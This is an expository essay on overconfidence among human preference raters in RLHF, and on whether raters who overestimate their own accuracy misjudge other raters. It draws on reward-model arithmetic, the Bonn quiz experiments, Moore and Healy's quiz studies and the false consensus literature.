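# Overconfidence among human preference raters and what they assume about other raters

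## Preference labels, rater accuracy and the two questions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly chatbots, on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. These people are called raters, and each choice they record is a preference label. A developer uses thousands of labels to train a reward model, a separate model that scores any answer. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

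Raters make mistakes, and people tend to think their judgements are better than they are. This raises two questions for anyone who relies on preference labels. Do raters who overestimate their own accuracy also misjudge other raters? And does telling raters what share of their past labels was wrong (error-rate feedback) make them less overconfident and improve their labels?

### From a choice to a reward

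Raters see a prompt and two answers and pick one, but they do not always read everything first. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which studied how raters read while comparing answers, found that they often did not finish the answer they rejected and were more likely to reread the one they chose. Raters who read less did not disagree more with others in that dataset, so the skipping may be mostly harmless, though they could still miss something late in an answer.

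The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard early recipe, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Developers first use about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people, to teach a language model to follow instructions. They then train a reward model on comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Finally, they use that reward model to train the language model on another 31,000 prompts.

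To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers A is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If one writes each strength as e raised to a score r, this becomes the logistic function of the difference in scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

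When the two rewards are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. That chance rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these chances, so a reward is meaningful only relative to another reward.

Training processes the labels in batches. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice, and training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. If the model scores A one point above B, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when he chose B. In the second case, the adjustment raises B's score and lowers A's, whether the rater had a good reason or misread the prompt.

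The formula has no term for the rater, so a label from someone who was barely sure counts as much as one from someone who was certain. This is how a rater's errors get into the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the reward model approximates human preferences and that nobody observes the true reward. Pooling many raters yields a single score that depends on how the developer sampled the comparisons and modelled the labels, so it is not a neutral "human preference" either.

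### What counts as a correct label

To judge whether a rater is overconfident, researchers need a rough idea of how often the rater is right. They compare the rater's labels with gold labels, which are the answers they treat as correct. Gold labels usually come from the researchers themselves, experts or a majority of raters. A rater's accuracy is the share of their labels that are correct. Their measured error rate is the share that differ from the gold labels, so it can differ from their true error rate if some gold labels are wrong.

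The gap can be large. Suppose a rater is right on 90% of items, the gold labels are also right on 90%, and the two sets of mistakes are independent. On a two-way choice, he differs from the gold label whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on 18% of items. If he says he is right on 90% of items, he is correct, but a researcher who scores him against the gold labels will measure 82% accuracy and record him as overconfident by eight points.

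Gold labels set by majority vote can also be wrong. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines the true preference on an item as the average over the whole population of raters, which in the simplest case is the share who prefer one answer. Sampling raters gives an estimate of this average, but a poor one when the sample is small. If 60% of the population prefers A, a majority of a random panel of nine will still prefer B about 27% of the time.

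For many items, it isn't clear that a correct answer exists. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed a preference on the spot from whatever came to mind. They also point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, so two raters can disagree while each is consistent. When they removed the most self-contradictory raters from two datasets of human feedback, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. But they accept that raters probably have stable preferences where one answer is plainly better.

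Studies of disagreement between raters support the same conclusion. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traced disagreements in two preference datasets to prompts that allowed several valid readings, to tastes in style and length, and to differing views on when a chatbot should refuse. Errors in the answers also contributed, since raters may miss an error or weigh it differently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts who rated chatbot answers about mental health also disagreed, most of all on suicide and self-harm. On one factor, boundaries, their intraclass correlation was 0.087, on a measure that is near 1 when ratings depend on the answer and near 0 when they depend on who is rating.

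*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement caused by lapses of attention or unclear guidelines (noise) from disagreement caused by raters' differing beliefs (signal). The concept of overconfidence about accuracy applies only to items where the disagreement is mostly noise. On other items, a rater who is 95% sure that he prefers A may be reporting his preference correctly.

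### Three kinds of overconfidence

Take a rater who labels 100 pairs with reliable gold labels and gets 75 right, which is also the average among his colleagues.

Overestimation means believing one's accuracy is higher than it is. If this rater thinks he got 90 right, he overestimates his accuracy by 15 points. Overestimation is the main sense of overconfidence for preference labels.

Overplacement is believing that one is better than others by more than the facts support. Suppose a rater and his average colleague both score 75. If he estimates his own score correctly but guesses that the average is 60, he overplaces himself by 15 points without overestimating his score. If he guesses 90 for both, he overestimates his score without overplacing himself.

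Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is correct. Suppose a rater labels ten batches, averages a score of 75, and each time says he is 90% sure that his score lies between 73 and 77. If only four of the ten scores fall in that range, he is far too certain, even though his estimate is right on average. Overprecision and overestimation are harder to tell apart on single two-way choices, because a rater who is 95% sure of each of 100 labels has in effect predicted that 95 of them are correct.

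These errors can occur separately, so evidence of one is weak evidence of another. In particular, a finding that people overestimate themselves does not establish whether they think less of their colleagues.

### Two beliefs about other raters

A rater can have beliefs about how accurate other raters are and about how well they know their own accuracy. These beliefs are easy to confuse, but they have different consequences. Suppose he correctly believes that a colleague is right 75% of the time, and she tells him she is 95% sure of a label on which they differ. If he thinks she knows her own accuracy, he should take the 95% seriously and probably give way. If he thinks she says 95% about everything, he should treat her label as 75% likely to be right.

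An overconfident rater might misjudge other raters in two ways. He might think they are more or less accurate than they are, or he might judge their accuracy fairly but be wrong about whether they also overestimate themselves.

Agreement is the most direct evidence that raters could have about each other. On a two-way choice, two raters give the same label when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a and b and their errors are independent, then

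agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

For a = b = 0.75, the raters agree on 0.5625 + 0.0625, or 62.5%, of items. Two fairly good raters therefore differ on more than a third of items, probably more than most people would guess. Real agreement rates are in this region. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports 76% agreement among raters OpenAI had screened for agreement and 63% among Anthropic's raters.

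The formula also shows how an error about oneself could lead to an error about others without any further bias. Suppose a rater with a true accuracy of 75% believes he is right 90% of the time, and notices that he agrees with a colleague on 62.5% of items. If he keeps believing the 90%, he will infer that her accuracy, b, is about 66%, when it is actually 75%. A rater who has never seen an agreement rate may instead base his estimate of her accuracy on his belief about his own, which psychologists call projection. He then puts her at 90% as well and expects the two of them to agree on 82% of items.

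Independence is a strong assumption, and *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) notes that it often fails. *JABER* (2026), which proposes a quality-control method for labels, describes the usual failure, in which two judges both favour the longer answer, or the one they saw first, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. Two raters who are each 75% accurate could agree on every item if they err on exactly the same ones, or on only half if they never err together. An agreement rate is therefore poor evidence of accuracy unless one knows something about the errors that raters share.

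People may sense some of this. *Emotion Ratings* (2021), a study of emotion labels, found that annotators were less confident on items where they disagreed with others, and took this to mean that people predict when their own judgement will differ from other people's. But hard items would also lower both confidence and agreement, without anyone thinking about the other annotators.

### What the Alignment Project asks

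The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs the Alignment Project, a research fund launched in July 2025. The fund supports cognitive science among other fields, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. *Cognitive Science*, a page of the project's research agenda, treats errors by human judges as an open problem and raises several questions about confidence.

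The agenda asks whether developers can improve alignment by weighting labels by raters' stated confidence. They could give less weight to the choices a rater was unsure of, or to raters whose confidence is poorly calibrated, meaning that it doesn't match the share of their answers that are correct. The agenda also asks whether pooling several raters' confidence-weighted labels would help, and whether raters should discuss their preferences before recording them.

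Weighting a rater's labels by his confidence helps only if he is more confident when right than when wrong, an ability called discrimination, which is distinct from calibration. For example, a rater might report 95% confidence on half his items and be right on 85% of those, and report 80% on the other half and be right on 65%. He is overconfident throughout, but the labels he is more confident in are still more accurate. A rater who says 75% every time and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated on average, but weighting his labels by confidence has no effect because they all get the same weight. Overconfidence causes problems when labels are weighted across raters, because someone who always says 95% outweighs a more accurate colleague who reports lower confidence.

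The agenda assumes that AI outputs have a quality that someone could know in theory, even if no one can see it right away. Ghafouri and colleagues would dispute this for many items. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), the agenda's stated inspiration, Irving and Askell dealt with the practical side of this assumption. They asked whether one can tell good judges from bad and train people to judge better. An experimenter needs a source of truth to check either, so they proposed starting with questions to which the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not. Such questions are less like everyday preference items, which limits much of the evidence on overconfidence.

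The answers to both questions affect whether the agenda's proposals would work, though neither question appears in it explicitly. Discussion and pooling work better if raters know how much to trust each other, and weighting some raters more than others matters less if feedback can fix their calibration.

### The chain to be tested

Put together, the worry about overconfident raters is a chain of four links:

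self-belief → belief about other raters → label → reward model

A rater overestimates his own accuracy, which distorts his beliefs about other raters. Those beliefs change which answer he picks, and the reward model is fitted to his choices. Telling raters their error rates acts on the first step, their belief about their own accuracy, so any benefit would have to come through the effect of that belief on the later steps.

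The least clear step is how a rater's beliefs about others would affect his labels. A rater who works alone and never sees another person's choice has little reason to let his opinion of colleagues affect his labels. That opinion could matter if he has to predict the majority's choice, if he sees a colleague's label before settling on his own, or if raters discuss items, as UK AISI suggests they might. A rater's confidence in himself may also affect his labels directly, if it leads him to stop reading early.

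Feedback could also improve a rater's calibration without improving his labels. A rater who learns that a quarter of his labels were wrong may start to say he is 75% confident where he used to say 90%, but still pick the same answers. His labels improve only if he also takes more care, or if the developer weights them by his stated confidence.

As of late 2026, no published study appears to test this chain, or either of the two questions directly, on preference raters. The nearest work covers only parts of the chain. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) covers the label and the reward model. Raters did not notice when researchers swapped their recorded preference for the opposite one, and reward models learned from the unstable labels with no visible change in the standard measures. The paper recommends confidence calibration as one remedy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) addresses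 the same two links and offers a framework for auditing whether changes in a rater's state during the work distort the labels, and whether that distortion persists through the reward model into later training.

*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) reviews earlier studies of data labelling and finds that annotators' confidence scores are usually reliable, except that unskilled annotators tend to overestimate their skill. It adds that very skilled people tend to underrate themselves relative to their peers, which may mean they misjudge their peers as much as themselves.

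## The Bonn quiz on what overconfident people believe about others

In *Do You Know That I Am Biased?*, the economists Ludwig and Nafziger (2007) used a general-knowledge quiz to study what people who overestimate themselves believe about others. Their experiment involved 116 people at the University of Bonn. Some participants estimated their own quiz scores, and others judged whether those estimates were right. Because the quiz questions have known answers, doubtful gold labels can't explain the overconfidence.

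### What onlookers thought of the estimates

In Treatment A, twenty people answered seven hard multiple-choice questions and then estimated how many they had got right. Of the twenty, 60% overestimated their score. The average estimate was 3.4 and the average score about 2.3, an overestimate of 1.1 questions.

Another twenty people (Treatment B) read a full description of the quiz, saw the questions without the answers, and learned the quiz-takers' average estimate. They then said whether the true average was lower, higher or about the same (within half a question). About 75% thought the estimate was about right, and only 15% thought it was too high. Their guesses of the true average were on average only 0.2 below the quiz-takers' estimate.

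### How the payments revealed beliefs

Ludwig and Nafziger worried that people would protect their self-esteem if someone asked them directly how well they had done. They therefore gave each quiz-taker a table of payments and had her choose a number from 0 to 7. She earned 525 tokens (€2.50) if the number matched her true score and 30 tokens (14 cents) if it didn't. If she thinks a score has probability p, choosing it is worth

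p × u(525) + (1 − p) × u(30)

to her, where u is the value she puts on an amount of money. This rises with p for anyone who prefers more money to less, so her best choice is the score she thinks most likely. A scheme that punished big misses more than small ones would have used more of her knowledge, but it works only if people are neutral about risk, and many aren't.

The quiz-takers could also have cheated by leaving every question blank and then correctly "estimating" a score of zero. To prevent this, Ludwig and Nafziger paid 190 tokens for each right answer and explained the estimation task only after the quiz.

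The onlookers' payments worked the same way, with 1,680 tokens for the right verdict and 315 for a wrong one. This makes the 75% less striking than it looks. Suppose an onlooker thinks there is a 45% chance that the estimate was about right, a 40% chance that it was too high and a 15% chance that it was too low. He will choose "about right", even though he thinks overestimation is much more likely than underestimation. We learn little more from his numerical guess, because it had to be consistent with his verdict.

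The quiz-takers' estimates have a similar problem. Someone who gives a 40% chance to a score of 3, 35% to 2 and 25% to 1 will choose 3, the most likely score, although her average expected score is 2.15. Ludwig and Nafziger expected such gaps to cancel out across people, but they won't if most people's beliefs are skewed in the same direction. Some of the 1.1 questions could therefore come from the payment scheme.

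### Taking the quiz before judging others

The onlookers may not have known how hard it is to estimate one's own score on such a quiz. To check this, Ludwig and Nafziger had 17 new people take the quiz and estimate their own scores before judging the original quiz-takers (Treatment Q). Another 19 did the same, but their instructions asked directly whether the original quiz-takers had overestimated or underestimated themselves (Treatment W).

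| Who judged the quiz-takers | People | Estimate about right | Too high | Too low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only read about the quiz (B) | 20 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Took the quiz first (Q) | 17 | 59% | 24% | 18% |
| Took the quiz first, blunter wording (W) | 19 | 42% | 32% | 26% |

Taking the quiz seems to have made people a little more suspicious of the estimates, but the difference between the first two rows could easily be chance. The blunter wording had a clearer effect, but almost as many people in that group thought the estimate was too low as too high. They had learned to expect a bias, but not which direction it went in.

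Seeing the answers did help. The same 19 people took a second quiz of trick questions, in which an obvious-looking answer was wrong. This time they saw the correct answers before judging another twenty people who had taken it. Those twenty had estimated their average score at 4.6 when it was 1.2. Of the people judging them, 91% recognised the overestimation, but they put the true average at 2.9, which corrected only half of the error.

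### Overconfident people thought well of others

For participants who had taken the quiz themselves, Ludwig and Nafziger could compare beliefs about others with bias in estimating their own scores. In the group with the blunter wording, people who thought the quiz-takers had underestimated themselves had overestimated their own scores by 1.2 questions on average. Those who thought the quiz-takers were about right had overestimated their own scores by 0.75, and those who thought the quiz-takers had overestimated themselves had underestimated their own scores by 0.5.

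The higher a participant estimated his own score, the higher he guessed the quiz-takers' true average to be (a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly), so the overconfident participants did not look down on others. The pattern was less clear in the group with the neutral wording. The three people there who thought the quiz-takers had underestimated themselves were overconfident by 3 questions on average, but those who thought the quiz-takers had overestimated themselves were not underconfident.

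Ludwig and Nafziger's 2007 paper offers two explanations for the link. One is the false consensus effect: people who hold a belief or make a choice tend to think it is more common than other people do. The other is self-correction. Someone who believes that people generally overestimate their scores may compensate by lowering their own estimate too far.

The journal version, *Beliefs about overconfidence* (2011), reports the same overall pattern. Most participants thought others were unbiased, and only a few thought others were overconfident. Those who thought others were unbiased or underconfident were overconfident, while those who thought others were overconfident were underconfident. On average, participants overestimated both their own abilities and other people's.

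The 2011 article traces this partly to people's refusal to process information about themselves. They form an inflated view of their own ability and then project it onto others. In self-correction, a belief about others instead changes the belief about oneself.

How best to correct raters' beliefs depends on the direction of the effect. If the cause is projection, telling a rater his own error rate should also make his beliefs about his colleagues more accurate. If it is self-correction, it might be more useful to tell him how much raters in general overestimate themselves. Ludwig and Nafziger also worked with Marion Eberlein on how feedback changes self-assessment.

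### The false consensus effect

The idea that people judge others by themselves is much older than the Bonn quiz. In 1931, Katz and Allport found that the more students admitted to cheating, the more cheating they expected from other students. Ross, Greene and House (1977) named this tendency the "false consensus effect" and showed it in four studies at Stanford.

In one study, students imagined that a supermarket had filmed them praising the shop and wanted to use the film in a commercial. Those who said they would allow it estimated that 76% of their peers would too, while those who said they would refuse estimated 57%. In another, the experimenters asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a large sign that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students who agreed thought 62% of their peers would agree, while students who refused thought 33% would.

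The effect is a difference between two groups' estimates. Ross and colleagues stressed that a man who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows few people would do the same, but he thinks it less odd than other people do.

Such a difference can be reasonable. Fehrler, Renerte and Wolff (2020) point out that standard economic theory expects rational people to use themselves as evidence about others. The psychologist Robyn Dawes defended Ross's students on these grounds in 1989, since a person's own choice is a sample of one from the population. Someone who initially considers every percentage equally likely should estimate that 67% of people would wear the sign if he would wear it himself, and 33% if he wouldn't. The students' estimates were close to this, at 62% and 33%.

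In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) tested whether people project their own views onto others more than they should. They asked 122 students whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality test and what share of the population would agree, then compared the estimates with the real figures. Students who gave their own answers reasonable weight as evidence should overestimate agreement no more for statements they agreed with than for the others. The students did lean towards their own answers, but only slightly (an average correlation of 0.16).

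Krueger and Clement warned some students about the bias towards their own answers and showed others the true percentage after each estimate, but neither measure detectably reduced the bias. In a later experiment, students still leaned towards their own answers after seeing 20 randomly chosen people all give the same response. This feedback was about the population, not the students' own accuracy, so the results don't show that error-rate feedback would fail.

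These studies concern opinions and choices, and the link to overconfidence is less well established, though there is a hint of one among conspiracy believers. According to PsyPost's *Conspiracy believers tend to overrate their cognitive abilities*, even believers in very fringe theories thought they were in the majority, and the overconfident ones especially overestimated how many people agreed with them.

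### Projection as a formula

One can write projection as a weighted average:

belief about others = w × self-estimate + (1 − w) × other information

Here w is the weight, from 0 to 1, that a person gives to his view of himself. Suppose a rater thinks he is right on 85% of items and gives this a weight of 0.6. He also has information, perhaps from the project's manager, that raters are right on 70%. He will then estimate his colleagues' accuracy at

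0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.51 + 0.28 = 0.79

If everyone, including him, is actually right on 70% of items, he overestimates himself by 15 points and his colleagues by 9. He still thinks he is 6 points better than they are, so he overplaces himself even though he overestimates them too. Feedback that lowered his self-estimate to 70% would correct all three errors.

Projection can also mislead a rater who isn't overconfident. If he is right on 85% of items, he will still estimate that his colleagues are right on 79%. Researchers therefore have to measure people's actual accuracy before they can attribute a mistaken belief about others to overconfidence.

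The formula also shows that projection alone could produce most of the pattern in the Bonn quiz. Suppose a participant knows that the quiz-takers' average estimate was 3.4 and uses a weight of 0.6. If he estimates his own score at 5, he will put their true average at 4.4 and conclude that they underestimated themselves. If he estimates his own score at 2, he will put their true average at 2.6 and conclude that they overestimated themselves. On such a hard quiz, a person who gives himself a 5 is also more likely to be overconfident than one who gives himself a 2, so overconfident participants would tend to think others underconfident even without any self-correction.

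The value of 0.6 is only an illustration, and the experiment suggests a smaller one. Ludwig and Nafziger had 20 more people take the quiz and then guess the true score of a single quiz-taker, for each estimate she might have given (Treatment S). The line that best fitted their guesses was

guess = 0.16 × own estimate + 0.51 × own true score + 0.63 × her estimate + 0.63

Someone who estimated his own score one question higher would therefore guess only 0.16 higher for her, if his true score and her estimate stayed the same. These numbers aren't quite the weights in the projection formula, since they add up to more than 1. It is also odd that a participant's true score affects his guess so much when he didn't know it. Perhaps people who knew more of the answers found the questions easier and expected others to find them easier too.

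A participant's own estimate had an influence mostly when the quiz-taker had given the same estimate. Participants accepted the quiz-taker's estimate as correct 60% of the time when it matched their own and 22% of the time when it differed. When Ludwig and Nafziger left out the matching cases, a participant's own estimate no longer had a statistically significant effect. This looks more like a belief that anyone who agrees with them is probably right than like averaging.

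### Trusting one's own self-assessment

These 20 participants knew that people misjudge themselves. For every possible estimate, at least half of them thought the quiz-taker had got her score wrong. But they raised low estimates and lowered high ones by roughly the amount appropriate for random errors, and didn't expect her to tend to overestimate her score. A rater who thinks this way would expect a colleague's stated confidence to be a bit off, but wouldn't discount it enough if she were overconfident.

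Ludwig and Nafziger also tested whether people trust their own self-assessments more than other people's. They offered participants two bets that paid the same if the participant and the others had both judged themselves correctly, or both incorrectly. If only the participant was correct, the first bet paid 500 tokens and the second 300. If only the others were correct, the payments were reversed. Participants who chose the first bet therefore thought it more likely that only they were right than that only the others were. In the group with the blunter wording, participants simply said who they thought was right.

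In both groups that judged the quiz-takers' average after taking the quiz, participants most often believed that they had judged themselves correctly and that the quiz-takers, on average, had not. This is strange because random errors by twenty people mostly cancel out in an average, while a single person's error doesn't. The participants' own estimates also had to be exactly right to count as correct, whereas the quiz-takers' average could be off by half a question.

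The participants who bet on themselves were also more overconfident. Overconfident people therefore tended to estimate other people's scores generously and to trust their own self-knowledge more than other people's. An overconfident rater might think his colleague is good at the job and still go with his own label when they disagree, because he thinks his confidence is a better sign of being right than hers.

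### How far the result carries over

The groups were small. Of the 19 people who got the blunter wording, eight thought the quiz-takers' confidence was about right, six thought them overconfident and five thought them underconfident. If one of those five had given an estimate 3 questions lower, the group's average overestimation would have fallen from 1.2 to 0.6.

Ludwig and Nafziger also didn't change participants' self-estimates to see whether their beliefs about others would change too. If a participant happened to guess his own score too high, projection would raise his guess about others, but the same correlation could arise if the questions looked easier to some people than they were. A better test would give randomly chosen people good or bad news about their own scores and then ask them to estimate other people's. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023), in *Failures in Forecasting*, did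 something similar for tastes. They varied how much of a tedious task people had done and found that people projected their current willingness to work onto others, even when the others were obviously in a different position. This is good evidence that projection happens, though being tired of a task is quite different from being wrong about one's accuracy.

The onlookers' guesses are harder to explain by projection. The onlookers never took the quiz, so they had no score of their own to project, although some may have tried the questions in their heads. They put the quiz-takers' average at about 3.2, which was 0.9 too high. The people who took the quiz and got the blunter wording put it at 3.4, or 1.1 too high. Having a score to project therefore added little, if anything, to the average error. Most of that error probably came from taking the quiz-takers' own estimate at face value. Projection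 better explains why some participants guessed higher than others.

The difficulty of the questions may also matter. Moore and Healy can explain overestimation on hard tasks without assuming any bias, and find that it reverses on easy ones. People would also either know the answer to a Bonn question or not, whereas a rater comparing two decent answers is usually somewhere in between. Raters usually have no figure like the 3.4 to start from, so with less information about their colleagues, they may rely more on their view of themselves than the Bonn participants did.

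## Moore and Healy's quizzes on hard and easy tasks

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy proposed that people might overestimate both their own performance and other people's because a task is harder than they expected. They tested this with quizzes of varied difficulty. In their theory, people can make both errors without flattering themselves or assuming that others are more like them than they really are.

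### Eighteen quizzes

In the experiment, 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes. The quizzes covered six topics, including science, films and sport, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each. Students knew nothing about a quiz before it began.

Before each quiz, a student estimated her own score and that of another student. The computer picked the other student at random from those who had already taken the quiz. She estimated both scores again after answering the questions. She then saw the correct answers, marked her own quiz and estimated the other student's score a third time. Finally, she learned both scores and how she ranked.

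For each estimate, the student divided 100% of probability among the eleven possible scores. If she had given the true score a probability of p, she earned (in dollars)

1 + 2p − (the sum of the squares of all eleven probabilities)

Suppose she puts 70% on a score of 1 and 30% on a score of 2. She earns $1.82 if the true score is 1 and $1.02 if it is 2. Someone who cares only about average earnings does best under this rule by reporting her real beliefs. Researchers could learn only the score a person thought most likely from the Bonn payments, but with this rule they learn the probability she gives each score and can calculate the average score she expects.

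| Quiz | True score | Estimate of own score | Estimate of the other student's score (approximate) | Overplacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | 8.2 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 5.9 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 2.9 | −1.36 |

These are averages from just after the students answered the questions. The approximate estimates of the other student's score are calculated from the overplacement figures, assuming the other students did equally well on average.

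On hard quizzes, students thought they had got twice as many questions right as they had, but they also thought the other student had scored higher than them. On easy quizzes, they slightly underestimated their own scores and underestimated the other student's by more, so they thought they had scored higher. Before the quizzes, they expected the same average score, 5.36, for themselves and the other student, even though the advertisement that recruited them was likely to attract people who liked trivia.

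Overestimation and overplacement therefore moved in opposite directions across the 18 quizzes, with a correlation of −0.64. Among people who took the same quiz, the correlation was positive, at 0.29. Moore and Healy consider the positive correlation trivial, because overestimating one's own score raises both measures. But it matters for preference raters, because a batch of difficult items could make raters on average believe they are worse than their colleagues, while the most overconfident raters still rank themselves higher than the other raters rank themselves.

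Some of the overestimation on hard quizzes may come from the way students reported their beliefs. A student with a true score of 0 or 1 has almost no room to guess too low. If she is 90% sure that she got 1 and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining scores, her average estimate is 1.44. People who dislike risk would also spread their probabilities more widely under this payment rule. However, the students probably didn't hedge much, because their ranges were generally too narrow. Across all the estimates, the ranges they rated about 90% likely to contain the true score did so only 73% of the time.

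### How an unbiased person would make these errors

Moore and Healy explain the pattern with a model of how people update their beliefs. They divide a person's score into two parts:

score = S + L

S is the average score on the task, which is high when the task is easy. L is how far this person's score is above or below that average, through skill or luck. Before starting, he has no reason to think he is better or worse than others, so he expects the same average score (his prior) for himself and for them.

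After the task, he has a feeling about how well he did. This is his signal:

signal = S + L + noise

Suppose the signal is lower than his prior. The task may have been harder than he expected (a low S), he may have done worse than other people (a low L), or his feeling may be wrong (noise). He can't tell which, so he divides the shortfall among the three according to how much each usually varies. The variance, written "var" below, measures this variation.

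His own score depends on both S and L, so his belief about himself moves from the prior towards the signal by the fraction

(var(S) + var(L)) / (var(S) + var(L) + var(noise))

Other people's scores share only S with his, so his belief about them moves by the smaller fraction

var(S) / (var(S) + var(L) + var(noise))

The article also prints the second fraction for beliefs about oneself, but Moore and Healy's assumptions imply the first.

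Take a rater who expects to be right on 80% of items. The batch is hard, and he and his colleagues are all right on 60%. His feeling about his performance happens to be accurate, so his signal is 60%. If the variances of S, L and the noise are in the ratio 3 : 3 : 4, the two fractions are 0.6 and 0.3. He then estimates

his own accuracy: 0.80 − 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.68

his colleagues' accuracy: 0.80 − 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.74

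He overestimates himself by 8 points and his colleagues by 14, so he thinks he is 6 points worse than they are. On an easy batch where everyone gets 90% of items right and his signal is 90%, he would estimate 86% for himself and 83% for them. He would underestimate everyone and think he is 3 points better than his colleagues.

"Hard" here means harder than the person expected. If a rater gets 70% of items right, the task is hard for him if he expected to get 85% and easy if he expected 60%. To predict which way raters will err, a researcher therefore has to know both their actual accuracy and the accuracy they expected before they started.

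The students' estimates fit the model fairly well. After a hard quiz, their estimates of their own scores had moved 83% of the way from what they had expected to the actual score, but their estimates of the other student's score had moved only about 54% of the way. After an easy quiz, the figures were about 94% and 80%. Under the model, the fractions should be the same for hard and easy quizzes, but Moore and Healy suggest that they differed because people had better information about easy quizzes. Everyone knows whether they can name the capital of the United States, but someone who guesses at the best-selling album of all time may have no idea whether the guess was right.

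The students also seem to have known more about difficulty than the model allows. In the model, a person learns how hard the quiz was only through a feeling about his own score. Once we know that score, the quiz's average score should not help predict his estimate of others. But when Moore and Healy compared quizzes on which students had the same score and the same prior, students guessed 0.35 points higher for the other student for each extra point in the quiz's average. They could probably tell a question that everyone can answer from one they happened to know.

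### Whether feedback would help

Based on their model, Moore and Healy doubted that feedback would help much, because someone who already makes good use of poor information has little room to improve. Their students got full feedback after every quiz and showed no steady improvement. The students overestimated their scores by 1.15 questions on the first hard quiz and by 0.63 on the sixth, but no test for a linear trend over the six quizzes was statistically significant.

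But a student who scores 1 on a hard geography quiz learns little about how she will do on the next quiz, which might be an easy one about films. A rater's batches usually resemble each other more than those quizzes did. A rater who learns that he was right on 60% of the last batch can reasonably expect about 60% on the next, so the experiment may understate how much feedback would help him.

### The same beliefs with and without bias

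The model could also explain why participants in the Bonn quiz who estimated higher scores for themselves also expected higher scores from others. If two equally accurate raters in the hard batch receive signals of 55% and 65%, the first estimates 65% for himself and 72.5% for his colleagues, and the second estimates 71% and 75.5%. The second rater overestimates both himself and his colleagues more than the first does, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

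Differences in what raters expected would have a similar effect. With the same signal of 60%, a rater who had expected 90% would estimate 72% for himself and 81% for others, while one who had expected 70% would estimate 64% and 67%.

These estimates even fit the projection formula, with the prior as the other information. The rater who put himself at 68% had a prior of 80%, and

0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.74

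which is what he believes about his colleagues. The weight of 0.5 is var(S) / (var(S) + var(L)), the share of the variation in scores that comes from the task and not from the person. People should give their self-estimates more weight when difficulty varies a lot and raters are much alike, and less when raters differ a lot in skill. Projection is a bias only if the weight is larger than this.

### Whether it is rational to judge others by oneself

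Ross and colleagues attributed students' estimates of other people's choices to an egocentric bias. Dawes later defended the students, and psychologists have argued ever since about how much weight people should give their own choices when estimating what others would choose.

Krueger and Clement set out the arithmetic behind his argument with an urn of 100 red and blue chips, in which every mixture is equally likely. Someone draws a blue chip. This rules out the all-red urn and makes the urn with 80 blue chips 1.6 times as likely as before, since a blue chip is 1.6 times as likely from that urn as from an average one. If one updates the probability of every mixture in this way and averages the results, the chance that the next chip is blue rises from 50% to 67%. For a large urn, the general rule is

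chance of blue = (blue chips drawn + 1) / (chips drawn + 2)

A second blue chip raises the chance to 75% and a third to 80%. The first chip therefore changes the estimate most, and when people think about others, the first example they have is often themselves.

Dawes (1999) argued more generally that if a behavior's frequency in a population helps predict what an individual will do, then what the individual does also helps predict that frequency, because correlation works in both directions. Likewise, raters make more mistakes on hard items, so a rater's mistakes are evidence that the items are hard for everyone.

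Judging others by oneself can also be useful in practice. In *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy* (Hoch, 1987), people predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their average fellow graduate student, or their spouse. Overall, 65% of participants would have made better predictions if they had relied more on their own attitudes. Among those predicting consumers' attitudes, 63% relied on their own attitudes too much, compared with 16% of those predicting fellow students' attitudes. Hoch found that people had trouble choosing other information about the target and using it consistently, so their own attitudes were often a better guide. To a rater, others who passed the same screening test are probably more like fellow students than like the average consumer, though people who share attitudes may not be equally accurate.

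Even Krueger and Clement found that projection made students' estimates more accurate. In their experiment with the personality test, the average correlation between the estimates and the truth was only 0.07, and it fell to 0.01 when Krueger and Clement removed the influence of the students' own answers.

Krueger and Clement object that people don't treat their own answer as just one random draw from the population. They asked another 97 students whether they agreed that "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", and what percentage of people would agree. Each student then saw one other person's answer, supposedly picked at random, and made another estimate. Students who agreed with the statement themselves gave estimates 21 points higher than students who disagreed. Estimates were less than 10 points higher when the other person had agreed than when that person had disagreed.

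When a student's answer conflicted with the other person's, the two should have roughly cancelled out. But students who agreed while the other person disagreed estimated 59%, and students who disagreed while the other person agreed estimated 47%. The students knew that other people project, yet they didn't correct their own estimates for it. They expected the other person's estimate to depend on his own answer about as much as theirs depended on their own.

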